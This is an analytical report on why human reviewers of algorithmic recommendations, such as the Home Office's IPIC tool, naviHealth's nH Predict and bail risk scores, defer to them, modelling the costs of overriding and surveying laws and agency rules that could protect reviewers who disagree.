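If reviewers have to give written reasons only when they reject a recommendation, accepting it becomes the quicker choice. The UK Home Office appears to have set up one of its immigration enforcement tools, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), in this way. According to the department's description in a decision notice from the ICO, IPIC applies rules to people's records and recommends which immigration action officials might consider next.

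Privacy International, a British campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have less time to change an accepted recommendation than a rejected one, which makes a hasty acceptance harder to correct. The training materials mention deportations, conditions for people on immigration bail, and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay if they lived in the UK before Brexit.

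Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO about IPIC and another Home Office tool on 18 August 2025, arguing that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. According to Computer Weekly, a technology news site, Privacy International argues in the 94-page submission that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents support the claim about how the screens work, but the claim about how officials respond is weaker because Privacy International's analysis does not include how often they reject recommendations. Anyone using this example should check whether the ICO has ruled on the complaint and the Home Office has changed the tool.

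Elsewhere, reviewers commonly have to do extra work to disagree with an algorithm. In Catalonia, a second person must approve any change to a RisCanvi risk level, according to Agudo and colleagues. Requiring extra work can be sensible if reviewers' overrides are often wrong, as those of most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were. But it also discourages reviewers from correcting errors, so the agency should decide whether to require it based on evidence. Reviewers may also see the extra work as a penalty, which the next section covers.

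Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 recommendations, override 80 of them and need two minutes to write each explanation:

| Decisions that need reasons | Writing time | Effort for the reviewer | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 160 minutes | Accepting is quicker | Why reviewers disagree, but not why they agree |
| Every decision | 2,000 minutes | Equal | Both, unless reviewers paste in stock phrases |
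| A random tenth | 200 minutes | Equal on average | Both, from a sample |
| None | None | Equal | Neither |

Requiring reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions adds almost as little work as requiring them to explain only overrides, and it doesn't encourage them to accept the algorithm's recommendations. The software should select a case only after the reviewer has entered her decision, and then ask for her reasons immediately, while she still remembers them. If she knew beforehand which cases were selected, she might take less care with the others. Knowing that she may have to explain any decision may also make her more careful. However, the sample would include only about eight of the 80 overrides, so the agency would take longer to learn what the algorithm misses.

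Requiring reasons for every decision makes sense when the stakes are high and cases are few. One sentence naming the decisive fact is enough, and it helps show that a person took part in the decision. An agency that asks for no reasons saves time but will struggle to prove that its reviewers considered the cases.

An agency can also require reasons for every harsh outcome, whatever the algorithm recommended. An official who starts a deportation would have to explain it even if IPIC had proposed it, but could reject the proposal without giving reasons. Officials would therefore have to explain the decisions where a mistake does the most damage to the person concerned. The rule would be a poor one for a child protection hotline, because closing a report can also do serious harm. None of the experiments above compared these rules, so an agency should try them on a small scale first.

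### How many minutes and how many people

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and each takes 12 minutes to review, the average in Douglas County. That is 200 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the office needs 34 reviewers. If it has only ten, they have 60 hours between them, or 3.6 minutes a case.

The rule on reasons also has a stronger effect when time is short, because reviewers who are already behind will notice the extra time. A two-minute explanation adds a sixth to a 12-minute review but more than half to a 3.6-minute one.

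The other design choices affect staffing too. The table assumes that recording a provisional answer takes one minute and writing reasons takes two. Its last row follows an EDPS suggestion that two people could assess a case without knowing each other's answer.

| Arrangement | Minutes per case | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic review | 12 | 200 | 34 |
| With reasons for a random tenth | 12.2 | 203 | 34 |
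| With a provisional answer | 13 | 217 | 37 |
| With reasons for every decision | 14 | 233 | 39 |
| Two independent reviewers for every case | 24 | 400 | 67 |

These are the numbers of people who must be at work each day. If a fifth of the staff are usually on leave, ill or in training, the office has to employ 43 people to have 34 present. Even then, on a day with 1,200 cases, it would be 36 staff hours short and have 180 cases left over.

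The Douglas County teams took twelve minutes on average, with a range from one minute to 40. If a manager makes the average a limit for each case, reviewers lose time on the difficult reports, where they are most likely to need it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In Poland, employment office advisers could change the category software had assigned to a job seeker, but the EDPS lists excessive workloads among the reasons they could not intervene effectively.

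No study establishes how long a good review takes, and the time needed will differ between a missing payslip and a suspected injury. An office can make its own estimate by giving experienced reviewers old cases with known errors, setting no time limit, and recording how long they take to find the errors. It should do this before deciding how many people to hire, because a figure worked out from the budget only shows how many minutes the office can afford.

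An office that can pay for only ten reviewers can examine 300 cases a day at 12 minutes each. If the other 700 wait, the queue will reach 3,500 after a five-day week. If they go ahead without review, they become solely automated decisions, with the legal consequences that follow in the EU and the UK. An enforcement agency has an easier solution, because it can raise the threshold for flagging people until its tool produces about 300 recommendations a day. A benefits office cannot turn applicants away like that, so it has to hire more reviewers, simplify the rules so that each case takes less time, or find a lawful way to decide the simplest cases automatically.

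## What it costs a reviewer to disagree

A reviewer may have the authority, information and time to correct a recommendation and still let it stand, because disagreeing would harm her. The harm can take five forms:

- formal discipline, such as a warning, compulsory retraining or dismissal;
- targets for agreement, which count her disagreements against her even if every one was right;
- extra work, such as a written reason or a second signature;
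- blame if her override turns out to be wrong;
- damage to her career or contract, such as a missed promotion or a contract that nobody renews.

Reviewers who correct a real error avoid blame for a mistaken override, but they can still face the other consequences of disagreeing.

### Targets and discipline at naviHealth

The most detailed evidence on targets and discipline comes from a private company doing publicly funded work. Medicare Advantage plans are taxpayer-funded health insurance that private insurers run for older and disabled Americans. Several large insurers used naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage patients' nursing home stays after hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need by comparing them with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager ran the algorithm, followed the patient's progress, and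 either asked for more days or recommended ending payment. A naviHealth doctor made the final decision.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the American health news outlet STAT, obtained confidential documents with the case managers' performance goals. In 2022, a case manager had to keep her patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, the company cut the margin to less than 1 percent. The margin applied to her patients' combined days, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days in total.

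If one of those ten patients catches pneumonia and needs five extra days, the case manager will miss her target unless the other nine leave early by at least four days in total. The 2023 goal also counted the short stays of patients who soon went back to hospital, so those patients would presumably have made the target easier to meet.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. If they repeatedly tried to extend stays beyond the projected date, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target may not have been the only reason. Lynch said her supervisor also complained that too many of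 her patients appealed.

UnitedHealth said that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If case managers missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors looked more closely at the possible reasons. The company also said that doctors made every decision to refuse payment, applying Medicare's rules.

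The company confirmed that the target existed, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence on what happened to people who missed it is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous for fear of retaliation. Nobody has compared similar patients with and without the target, so its effect on the length of their stays is unknown.

The doctors' part in the process shows why an inspector should look beyond the person who signs the decision. A case manager under pressure to meet a target might never ask for more days, and the doctor would then have no disagreement to consider. Those who did ask said that doctors refused most of their requests. In 2021 staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." (The company said it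 was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read all the documents.)

Medicare's rules changed in January 2024. Insurers must now base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. The regulator announced audits, but Ross said in an interview for Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* that there was "really no enforcement mechanism." The rule, as Ross and Herman describe it, covers decisions about patients. It does not obviously stop an insurer from judging its staff by how closely they follow a prediction.

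In late 2023, patients filed class actions against UnitedHealth, naviHealth and another insurer, Humana. In February 2025, a federal judge reportedly allowed part of the case against UnitedHealth to continue. The case's status may have changed since then, so it is worth checking before citing it. The plaintiffs are patients who lost care, so even a final judgment might not settle how the company treated its staff.

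### Extra work and pressure in Allegheny

The burdens of disagreeing are milder at the Allegheny hotline. In a 2022 study summarized by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback about the tool.

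Screeners who disagreed with the score needed a supervisor's approval and had to give a written reason. Explaining a disagreement was harder because they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. Screeners could still point to the details of the allegation.

The county emphasizes that staff always have discretion, which is compatible with what the screeners said. Supervisors did override many flags, but nobody knows how many they would have overridden if disagreeing had been as easy as agreeing. The interviews are good evidence that some staff felt pressure, since the county had little reason to exaggerate it. But the interviews cover 13 people in one office and cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed.

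The county's summary does not mention whether managers tracked how often each screener disagreed. Staff beliefs about this may matter as much as the facts. A screener might suspect that her disagreements appear in the monthly reports that county leaders read. If she is wrong, telling her so would remove some of the pressure to agree, with no downside.

Some Chinese courts reportedly use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and flags a sentence outside the suggested range. The judge may then have to justify the sentence to a superior. Which courts do this, in which years, and whether the warnings count in a judge's appraisal should be confirmed before the example is used. If a warning only prompts the judge to look again, it takes her a few minutes and may catch a mistake. If the court also counts warnings when it decides on promotions, it in effect sets judges a target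 for agreeing with the software.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

Kentucky's bail reform allows a better test of how blame affects reviewers, because overriding the recommendation there took almost no work. A judge decided by phone and only had to give the court officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Before June 2011, judges could already be told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If a recommendation matters only because it tells a judge how risky someone is, the law should not have changed judges' decisions.

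Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants served as the comparison group because the law introduced no recommendation for them. Before the law took effect, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, this share rose 15 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright dealt with this in three steps:

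1. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the release rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80 percent of cases.
2. At the line between moderate and high risk, both the label and the recommendation change. The difference in release rates there grew by 6.2 points after the law.
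3. Some of that growth could come from judges who had previously ignored the label. Allowing for them leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself.

The recommendation made release without money bail 30 to 40 percent more likely for defendants near the high-risk line, compared with a base rate of only 16 percent just above it. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offenses who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see that they are low risk without an algorithm, yet their release rate rose about 15 points from 66 percent.

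Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made visible mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say she followed the legislature's advice. Albright cites a news report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

The study is strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions by more than the information it contains. It is weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because a default is easy to accept. Albright's wording has also varied. Albright (2024), an earlier version, credited "reputational cover", while the 2025 version describes the results as consistent with reduced liability. In an abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website,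 Albright refers only to "the cost of certain decisions", which allows other explanations.

Cover may also wear off. Albright's data end in 2013, before much of the reform's effect had faded.

Other research Albright cites points the same way. When the US immigration enforcement agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, its release rate fell by half, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. A 2012 study of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines found that mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected sentences.

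In Kentucky, this cover helped the reform by making judges more willing to release people. But a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain loses that cover, and may be blamed more than if there had been no recommendation. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the low bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist had a similar worry about letting a student go after a tool had rated the student high risk. These are anecdotes, but they show what a reviewer might fear.

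### Who gets the blame in experiments and in practice

Experiments can test more directly whether people blame a professional for overriding an algorithm. Participants typically read about a doctor who accepts or rejects a system's advice and harms a patient, then judge how much the doctor is at fault. Mock jurors reportedly judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a disease if an AI system had flagged it than if there was no system. They are reportedly more lenient towards a doctor who accepts advice to give the standard treatment. Both findings, and the size of the effects, need to be checked against the original studies.

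Even if the findings hold, they may not transfer to a benefits office. Jurors judge a doctor against accepted medical practice, while a caseworker answers mainly to a manager or, after a disaster, to the press. Participants in an experiment also know that the advice existed, whereas in a real office people may learn that a caseworker overrode a score only if the agency reveals it.

Following an algorithm does not always protect people from blame. After the false facial recognition match, the Detroit police disciplined officers who had relied on the system. How much blame staff face for following the algorithm when it is wrong, or overriding it when it is right, therefore depends partly on their agency. If its investigators ask only why someone departed from the score, staff will soon learn that agreeing is safer.

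### Careers, contracts and objections that go nowhere

Career damage is the hardest consequence to document, because managers who pass over a reviewer for promotion rarely record that she disagreed too often. A contractor can lose work without any formal decision if nobody renews the contract. Most of the available evidence is about what people fear. The former naviHealth employees who asked for anonymity feared professional as well as legal consequences, but that does not prove that they would have suffered any.

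The Australian royal commission on Robodebt, which reported in July 2023, is often cited on this point. It reportedly found that frontline staff had warned their superiors, to little effect, that the scheme was producing wrong debts. One compliance officer reportedly took her concerns as far as the head of the department in 2017. Readers can check the commission's report for what happened to her and to others who objected, since managers may have ignored their warnings without punishing them.

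Ignoring objections still discourages them. If someone writes three careful emails about wrong debts and the letters go out anyway, she has wasted her time and perhaps annoyed her manager, and she may not write a fourth. The naviHealth case managers were in a similar position when doctors refused most of their requests.

### How sure a reviewer has to be

A simple model shows how these costs combine. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability q. If she follows it and it is wrong, she suffers blame F. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers blame O. Overriding also costs her K in extra work, whether or not she is right. If she considers only her own costs, she expects to pay

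- q × F for following the recommendation;
- (1 − q) × O + K for overriding it.

She overrides when following would cost her more, which is when

q > (O + K) / (F + O)

The units are arbitrary, because only the relative sizes matter:

| Situation | F | O | K | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra work | 1 | 1 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Equal blame, some extra work | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Over 75% |
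| More blame for a mistaken override, no extra work | 1 | 4 | 0 | Over 80% |
| More blame for a mistaken override, some extra work | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | Over 90% |
| More blame for a mistaken override, more extra work | 1 | 4 | 1 | She never overrides |

In the last row, the extra work of overriding is as bad for her as the blame for following a wrong recommendation, so she gains nothing by overriding, even if she is certain the recommendation is wrong. A target for agreement or a threat of discipline works like K in this model, because it penalizes correct overrides too. A modest target combined with a short form could therefore stop all overrides, even if neither would do so alone.

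The reviewer's threshold can be far from the one that would serve the public. In the earlier example of a benefits office, overriding a refusal was worthwhile if the reviewer was more than 25 percent sure that it was wrong. A reviewer with the costs in the fourth row overrides a refusal only if she is more than 90 percent sure. If she thinks a refusal is 60 percent likely to be wrong, she lets it stand, and the claimant has to appeal.

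Objections that often fail raise the threshold further. Suppose the reviewer can only ask a superior to change the result, and he agrees half the time, whether or not she is right. She does the extra work every time but changes the result only every other time, so each change costs her twice as much work. With the numbers in the fourth row, K in effect rises from 0.5 to 1, and she stops objecting. (This assumes that a failed objection doesn't protect her from blame. If it does, she has a reason to object even when she expects to lose.)

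A high threshold for overriding can sometimes help. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made outcomes worse by overriding their tool, and making overrides harder might have prevented some of the weaker ones. But that works only if judges are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A judge who is sure that an out-of-state address matters will override anyway, while a more careful colleague with a better reason may give up.

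### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out whether anyone discovers the mistake. If a judge follows a recommendation to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, nobody finds out, so F is close to zero. Under the model, a judge who considered only the consequences for herself would never override such a recommendation. Yet the judge in Dane County overrode about half of them, so her own view of what the law and fairness required must have influenced her decisions.

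Professional conscience can be added as a cost M that the reviewer feels whenever she causes a wrong result, whichever way she erred. The condition becomes

q > (O + M + K) / (F + O + 2M)

With F = 1, O = 4 and K = 0.5 as before, a conscience cost of 5 lowers the threshold from 90 to about 63 percent. If she also cares more about a wrong refusal than a wrong grant, the threshold falls further for refusals. This may be why many staff disagree despite the costs. But conscience is a fragile safeguard. Former naviHealth case managers said they too often had to choose between their job performance and their conscience, and people in that position may leave or stop asking for more days.

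The model also takes the reviewer's doubts as given, although she usually has to work to form them. She might be 30 percent sure that something is wrong when she first sees a recommendation, and need ten minutes with the file to become 95 percent sure. If she expects trouble for disagreeing, she has less reason to read the file closely. She may then never learn that the recommendation was wrong, and if asked later, she can honestly say she saw no reason to override it.

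## Protecting reviewers who disagree

Most rules on human oversight, including the AI Act, give reviewers powers and training but don't protect them when they use those powers. One European law also provides that protection.

### The model in the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), regulates companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize paid work through an app or website. Their software assigns jobs, sets pay and can suspend a worker's account. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough people overseeing such decisions, with the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects these overseers from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

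The words "or its equivalent" help contractors, because a company can get rid of them without formally dismissing them. The directive does not define "other adverse treatment", but the phrase could naturally be read to include a poor appraisal or a lost promotion. The protection applies whether or not the override turned out to be right.

Who counts as an overseer is less clear. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and Article 11 gives workers a contact person who can explain a decision. The directive does not repeat the protection for the decision-maker or the contact person. An employee who refuses to close a driver's account may therefore have to argue that she was overseeing the software as well as making a decision.

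The directive also does little to help an overseer prove retaliation. A driver who loses her account after using her rights only has to establish facts that suggest a link, and the platform must then prove that it had another reason. Overseers do not get this help, so one whose contract ends after a series of overrides may have to prove the company's motive herself. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to the GDPR's higher limit for violations of Article 10 that concern data protection, but a fine does not reinstate the overseer.

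### Who is covered, and where

A child protection hotline or benefits office is not a digital labour platform, because it does not sell a service by organizing individuals' paid work. Member states may adopt rules that are more favorable to platform workers. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, Wray (2026) urges them to extend the rights on algorithmic management to all workers. Even that extension might not protect the reviewers discussed here, because the directive concerns decisions about workers. It might protect a personnel officer who overrides a city's shift-scheduling software, but not a caseworker who overrides a recommendation to stop someone's benefits. An agency that wants to use Article 10 as a model has to write its own version.

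A directive generally binds private companies only after a member state has written it into national law. Only four states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing so, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, as the Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met some of the requirements.

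Germany confirmed that it had missed the deadline and said its ministries were still discussing the bill, according to dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). A reviewer at a platform in Berlin therefore cannot yet count on Article 10 in a dispute with her employer. In May, Germany had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

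The European Commission can take member states to court if they adopt directives late. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the whistleblower directive, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). But some governments may be waiting, hoping that the EU will weaken its rules on platform work, and employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

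Estonia met the deadline but adopted only what the directive requires after lobbying by the platforms Bolt and Wolt, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. Its law requires a human to decide on account closures. Anyone who wants to copy the law should check how it protects the person who makes that decision.

### Judges, professionals and civil servants

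Judges have the strongest traditional protection. In most democracies, nobody can dismiss a judge over a ruling they dislike. A higher court can reverse the ruling, but the judge keeps her job and salary. Few other reviewers can count on being overruled without being punished. The protection is weaker where judges face elections, or where a court's president controls promotions and assignments.

Professional codes generally require doctors, nurses and social workers to use their own judgment. A nurse can cite her code when she refuses to follow a recommendation, and an employer may hesitate to order a breach of it. However, her regulator supervises her, not the hospital. It can discipline her for following a bad recommendation but normally cannot make the hospital rehire her if it fires her for refusing. Many benefits officials don't belong to a regulated profession.

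In many countries, permanent civil servants can be dismissed only for a good reason and can appeal, so they are unlikely to be dismissed for overriding an algorithm. These protections do less to prevent a poor appraisal, a transfer to the night shift or a missed promotion, and they often exclude contractors, temporary staff and new employees on probation.

A union agreement can protect reviewers from these smaller penalties, and an agency can negotiate one without waiting for a legislature. The agreement could ban targets for how often reviewers agree with the algorithm and let an arbitrator cancel an unfair appraisal. But many union agreements leave out supervisors, so in an office like Allegheny's, where a supervisor may make the final decision, the person who most needs protection might not be covered.

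### Why whistleblower law may not apply

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but most overrides do not allege any. Suppose an algorithm rates a report about a family as high-risk, and a supervisor closes it because a caseworker already visits the family every week. The supervisor thinks the algorithm's recommendation is wrong for this family, but she does not claim that anyone broke the law or disclose anything her agency did not know.

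The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. In the United States, the main law for federal employees covers reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public safety, but generally not disagreement with lawful policy choices. A reviewer who disputes a single risk score will rarely qualify for protection under either law.

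Whistleblower law could protect an official who reports a pattern of errors, such as software sending hundreds of people debts they do not owe, because she may well be reporting illegality. But the law could protect that complaint without protecting her refusal to approve individual debts. She may also need to report through a particular channel, so a remark to her team leader might not count.

Telling reviewers to present every disagreement as a disclosure would be a mistake, because it would turn a routine difference of opinion into an accusation against colleagues. Most staff would let the recommendation stand rather than make one.

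### Bills for clinicians who override AI

Health care is the field where American lawmakers have come closest to protecting ordinary disagreement. California's AB 2575, written by Assembly member Liz Ortega, would have barred employers from retaliating against staff who used their professional judgment in caring for patients. Staff could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

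The March 2026 version of AB 2575 protected only workers who overrode a system's output or asked to (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). By May, the bill also protected workers who relied on the output (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). This change was useful because it removed an unsure reviewer's incentive to override the output just to be protected.

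Hospitals objected that the bill went too far. A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient from any remedial action. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care, the level of care their profession expects. The association's letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that hospitals use AI only to assist clinicians, not to make decisions about care. If so, protecting clinicians who disagree with the AI should place little burden on hospitals.

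Newsom's reasons were narrower, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He considered the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both problems would come up in a public agency too. Few managers punish someone solely for an override, or at least few admit to it, and a personnel office may not know whether a decision about a child was reasonable.

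The vetoed bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden their system. That provision addressed Green's concern that blame falls on the person at the end of the process rather than on those who chose the tool.

Newsom did sign seven of the nine AI bills that unions wanted, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). Two of the new California laws partly cover the same ground, according to Holland & Knight:

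- AB 1979, in force from January 2027, requires hospitals, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional uses independent judgment when AI informs care.
- SB 947, in force from July 2027, says that an employer cannot discipline or dismiss someone on the basis of software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as work product or a supervisor's review.

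SB 947 might help a reviewer whose employer uses software to rate staff by how often they agree with an algorithm. It would not help much if her supervisor also wrote a critical review, because that review could count as the other evidence the bill requires.

An earlier California bill, AB 858 from the 2021–22 session, would have required hospital workers to get the approval of the patient's physician before overriding clinical software or guidelines (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). It would have protected workers who requested an override or discussed one with colleagues. Agencies should protect these discussions too, since talking to a colleague is often how a reviewer finds out whether her doubt is justified.

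The most detailed proposal is a federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill's text explicitly includes an adverse evaluation or performance review in its definition of adverse action. According to the advocacy site Modern Action, the bill covers government employers and requires a committee on each employer's AI tools, with non-managers in at least half the seats. It also restricts employers from sharing override data that identify individual clinicians, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*.

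The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, it would protect health professionals but not, for example, parole officers. It might cover a nurse who assesses people for home care but not a clerk who does much the same job.

New York's LOADinG Act of December 2024 covers automated decisions by state agencies. As passed, it reportedly required review by trained people with the authority to change the result and barred agencies from using such systems to displace staff or weaken union agreements. Amendments in early 2025 reportedly narrowed the act, so anyone relying on the review requirement should read the current text. Protecting staff from replacement by software does not stop a manager from giving a reviewer a lower performance rating for disagreeing with it.

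### How she decided and how it turned out

An agency can protect a reviewer from retaliation and still question her work. It can hold her accountable for how she reached a decision (process accountability) or for what happened afterwards (outcome accountability). In child protection, the two can conflict.

Suppose 3 percent of reports that supervisors close for good reasons are followed by serious harm to a child. A careful supervisor who closes 100 such reports has a 95 percent chance of at least one bad outcome, because 0.97 raised to the power of 100 is about 0.05. If her agency punishes bad outcomes, it will sooner or later punish nearly every careful supervisor. A careless colleague may meanwhile be lucky for years. Judging the process gives different results:

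| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| She checked the facts and had a good reason | Nothing to correct | Do not punish her; look for information she could not have had |
| She closed the report without opening the file | Correct her anyway | Correct her for not opening the file |

Outcomes still matter for judging the system as a whole. If closed reports lead to harm more often than the agency expected, something is wrong with the tool, the policy or the training, even if no single decision looks unreasonable.

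Research on automation bias gives some support to asking reviewers to answer for their work. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The study does not show that process accountability works better than outcome accountability, because accuracy is itself an outcome.

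The task also had right answers, which child protection decisions often lack. When the right answer is unknown, a manager who judges reviewers by outcomes is partly judging their luck.

A weakness of process accountability is that staff can learn to write a good explanation for any decision. Whoever reads the explanations should therefore check them against the file. If a supervisor wrote that services were already in place, the file should include a record of a caseworker's visit.

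### Honest error and recklessness in aviation

Aviation already makes this distinction. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

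EU aviation law uses the term "just culture" for a similar principle. Staff should not be punished for decisions that fit their experience and training, but this protection does not cover gross negligence or willful violations. To tell these apart, investigators often ask whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in that situation. If several would have, punishing one of them will not stop the others from making the same mistake.

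A hotline supervisor who misreads a date in a long file has usually made an honest error, while one who closes fifty reports unread to leave early is reckless. Many cases fall in between, such as a supervisor who skips a check that the whole office has dropped for lack of time. In that case, the aviation question suggests that the problem lies with the office rather than with her.

Two differences limit the comparison. A pilot reports something that went wrong, while an override is a normal part of a reviewer's job, so she should be protected from punishment without having to report it. A careless pilot also risks her own life, unlike a careless benefits official, so the agency has to check the official's work more actively. The choice of NASA to receive the reports is still a useful model, because people admit mistakes more readily to someone who cannot punish them.

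### A rule an agency could adopt

No law described above contains everything a public reviewer needs, but an agency could combine their best parts in a staff policy or a union agreement:

1. Nobody may set a target, quota or expected rate of agreement with the system, for one reviewer or for a team. This applies equally to contractors and their employers.
2. Managers may not use the number of overrides in appraisals, promotions or contract renewals. They may appraise how well a reviewer reasoned in a random sample of cases, which must include cases where she agreed with the system.
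3. A reviewer faces no sanction for accepting or rejecting a recommendation in good faith. She acts in good faith if she examined the relevant facts, honestly believed that her decision was right, and gave a reason that the law allows her to consider.
4. The agency asks for the same reasons, in the same detail, whether she agrees or disagrees.
5. A named person outside her line of management hears disputes about overrides and alleged retaliation, with advice from someone who knows the work. Staff may discuss a disagreement with colleagues before they decide.
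6. If she suffers a sanction after a disagreement and the facts suggest a link, the agency must prove that it would have done the same anyway. Otherwise the named person can restore her job, pay, contract or appraisal.

One reason for the ban on using override counts is that small counts are mostly noise. Suppose 40 equally good reviewers each handle 200 recommendations a year and have a 5 percent chance of overriding each one. On average, a reviewer will override ten, but by luck alone, one or two of the 40 will override more than 15. A manager who singles them out will be criticizing them for the mix of cases they happened to get.

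Under the rule, a manager may still notice that a reviewer has an unusual number of overrides and read some of her cases, but may not count the number itself against her. But a reviewer who learns that her total led to the extra attention may override less. Managers can make this less likely by reading some cases from every reviewer, including those who never disagree.

The sixth point responds to the California veto. Suppose a manager complains about a contractor's overrides, and a month later the agency does not renew her job. She had also submitted two late timesheets. If she must prove that the overrides were the only reason, the timesheets defeat her claim. Under the proposed rule, the agency has to show that it lets other contractors go for submitting two late timesheets. The rule borrows this shift in the burden of proof from the Platform Work Directive, which applies it to drivers.

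The named person needs the power to settle disputes himself. If he can only recommend that a manager reconsider, the manager whose decision caused the dispute will decide it again. He should also be able to rule quickly, because a contractor whose job ends on Friday gains little from a ruling in six months. A small agency that has nobody independent enough could share the role with a neighboring county.

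The rule removes the penalties for disagreeing and evens out the extra work, but it cannot remove public blame. A newspaper may still name the supervisor who closed a report before a child died. The agency can at least explain publicly why her decision was reasonable, and ask the same questions about the tool and the people who chose it as it asks about her.

### Prejudice and carelessness under protection

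The hospital association's objection to AB 2575 also applies to this rule, because it might protect reviewers who override badly. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made outcomes worse, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia departed from scores in ways that hurt Black defendants. Honesty alone is too weak a test, because a prejudiced reviewer may sincerely believe her decision is right.

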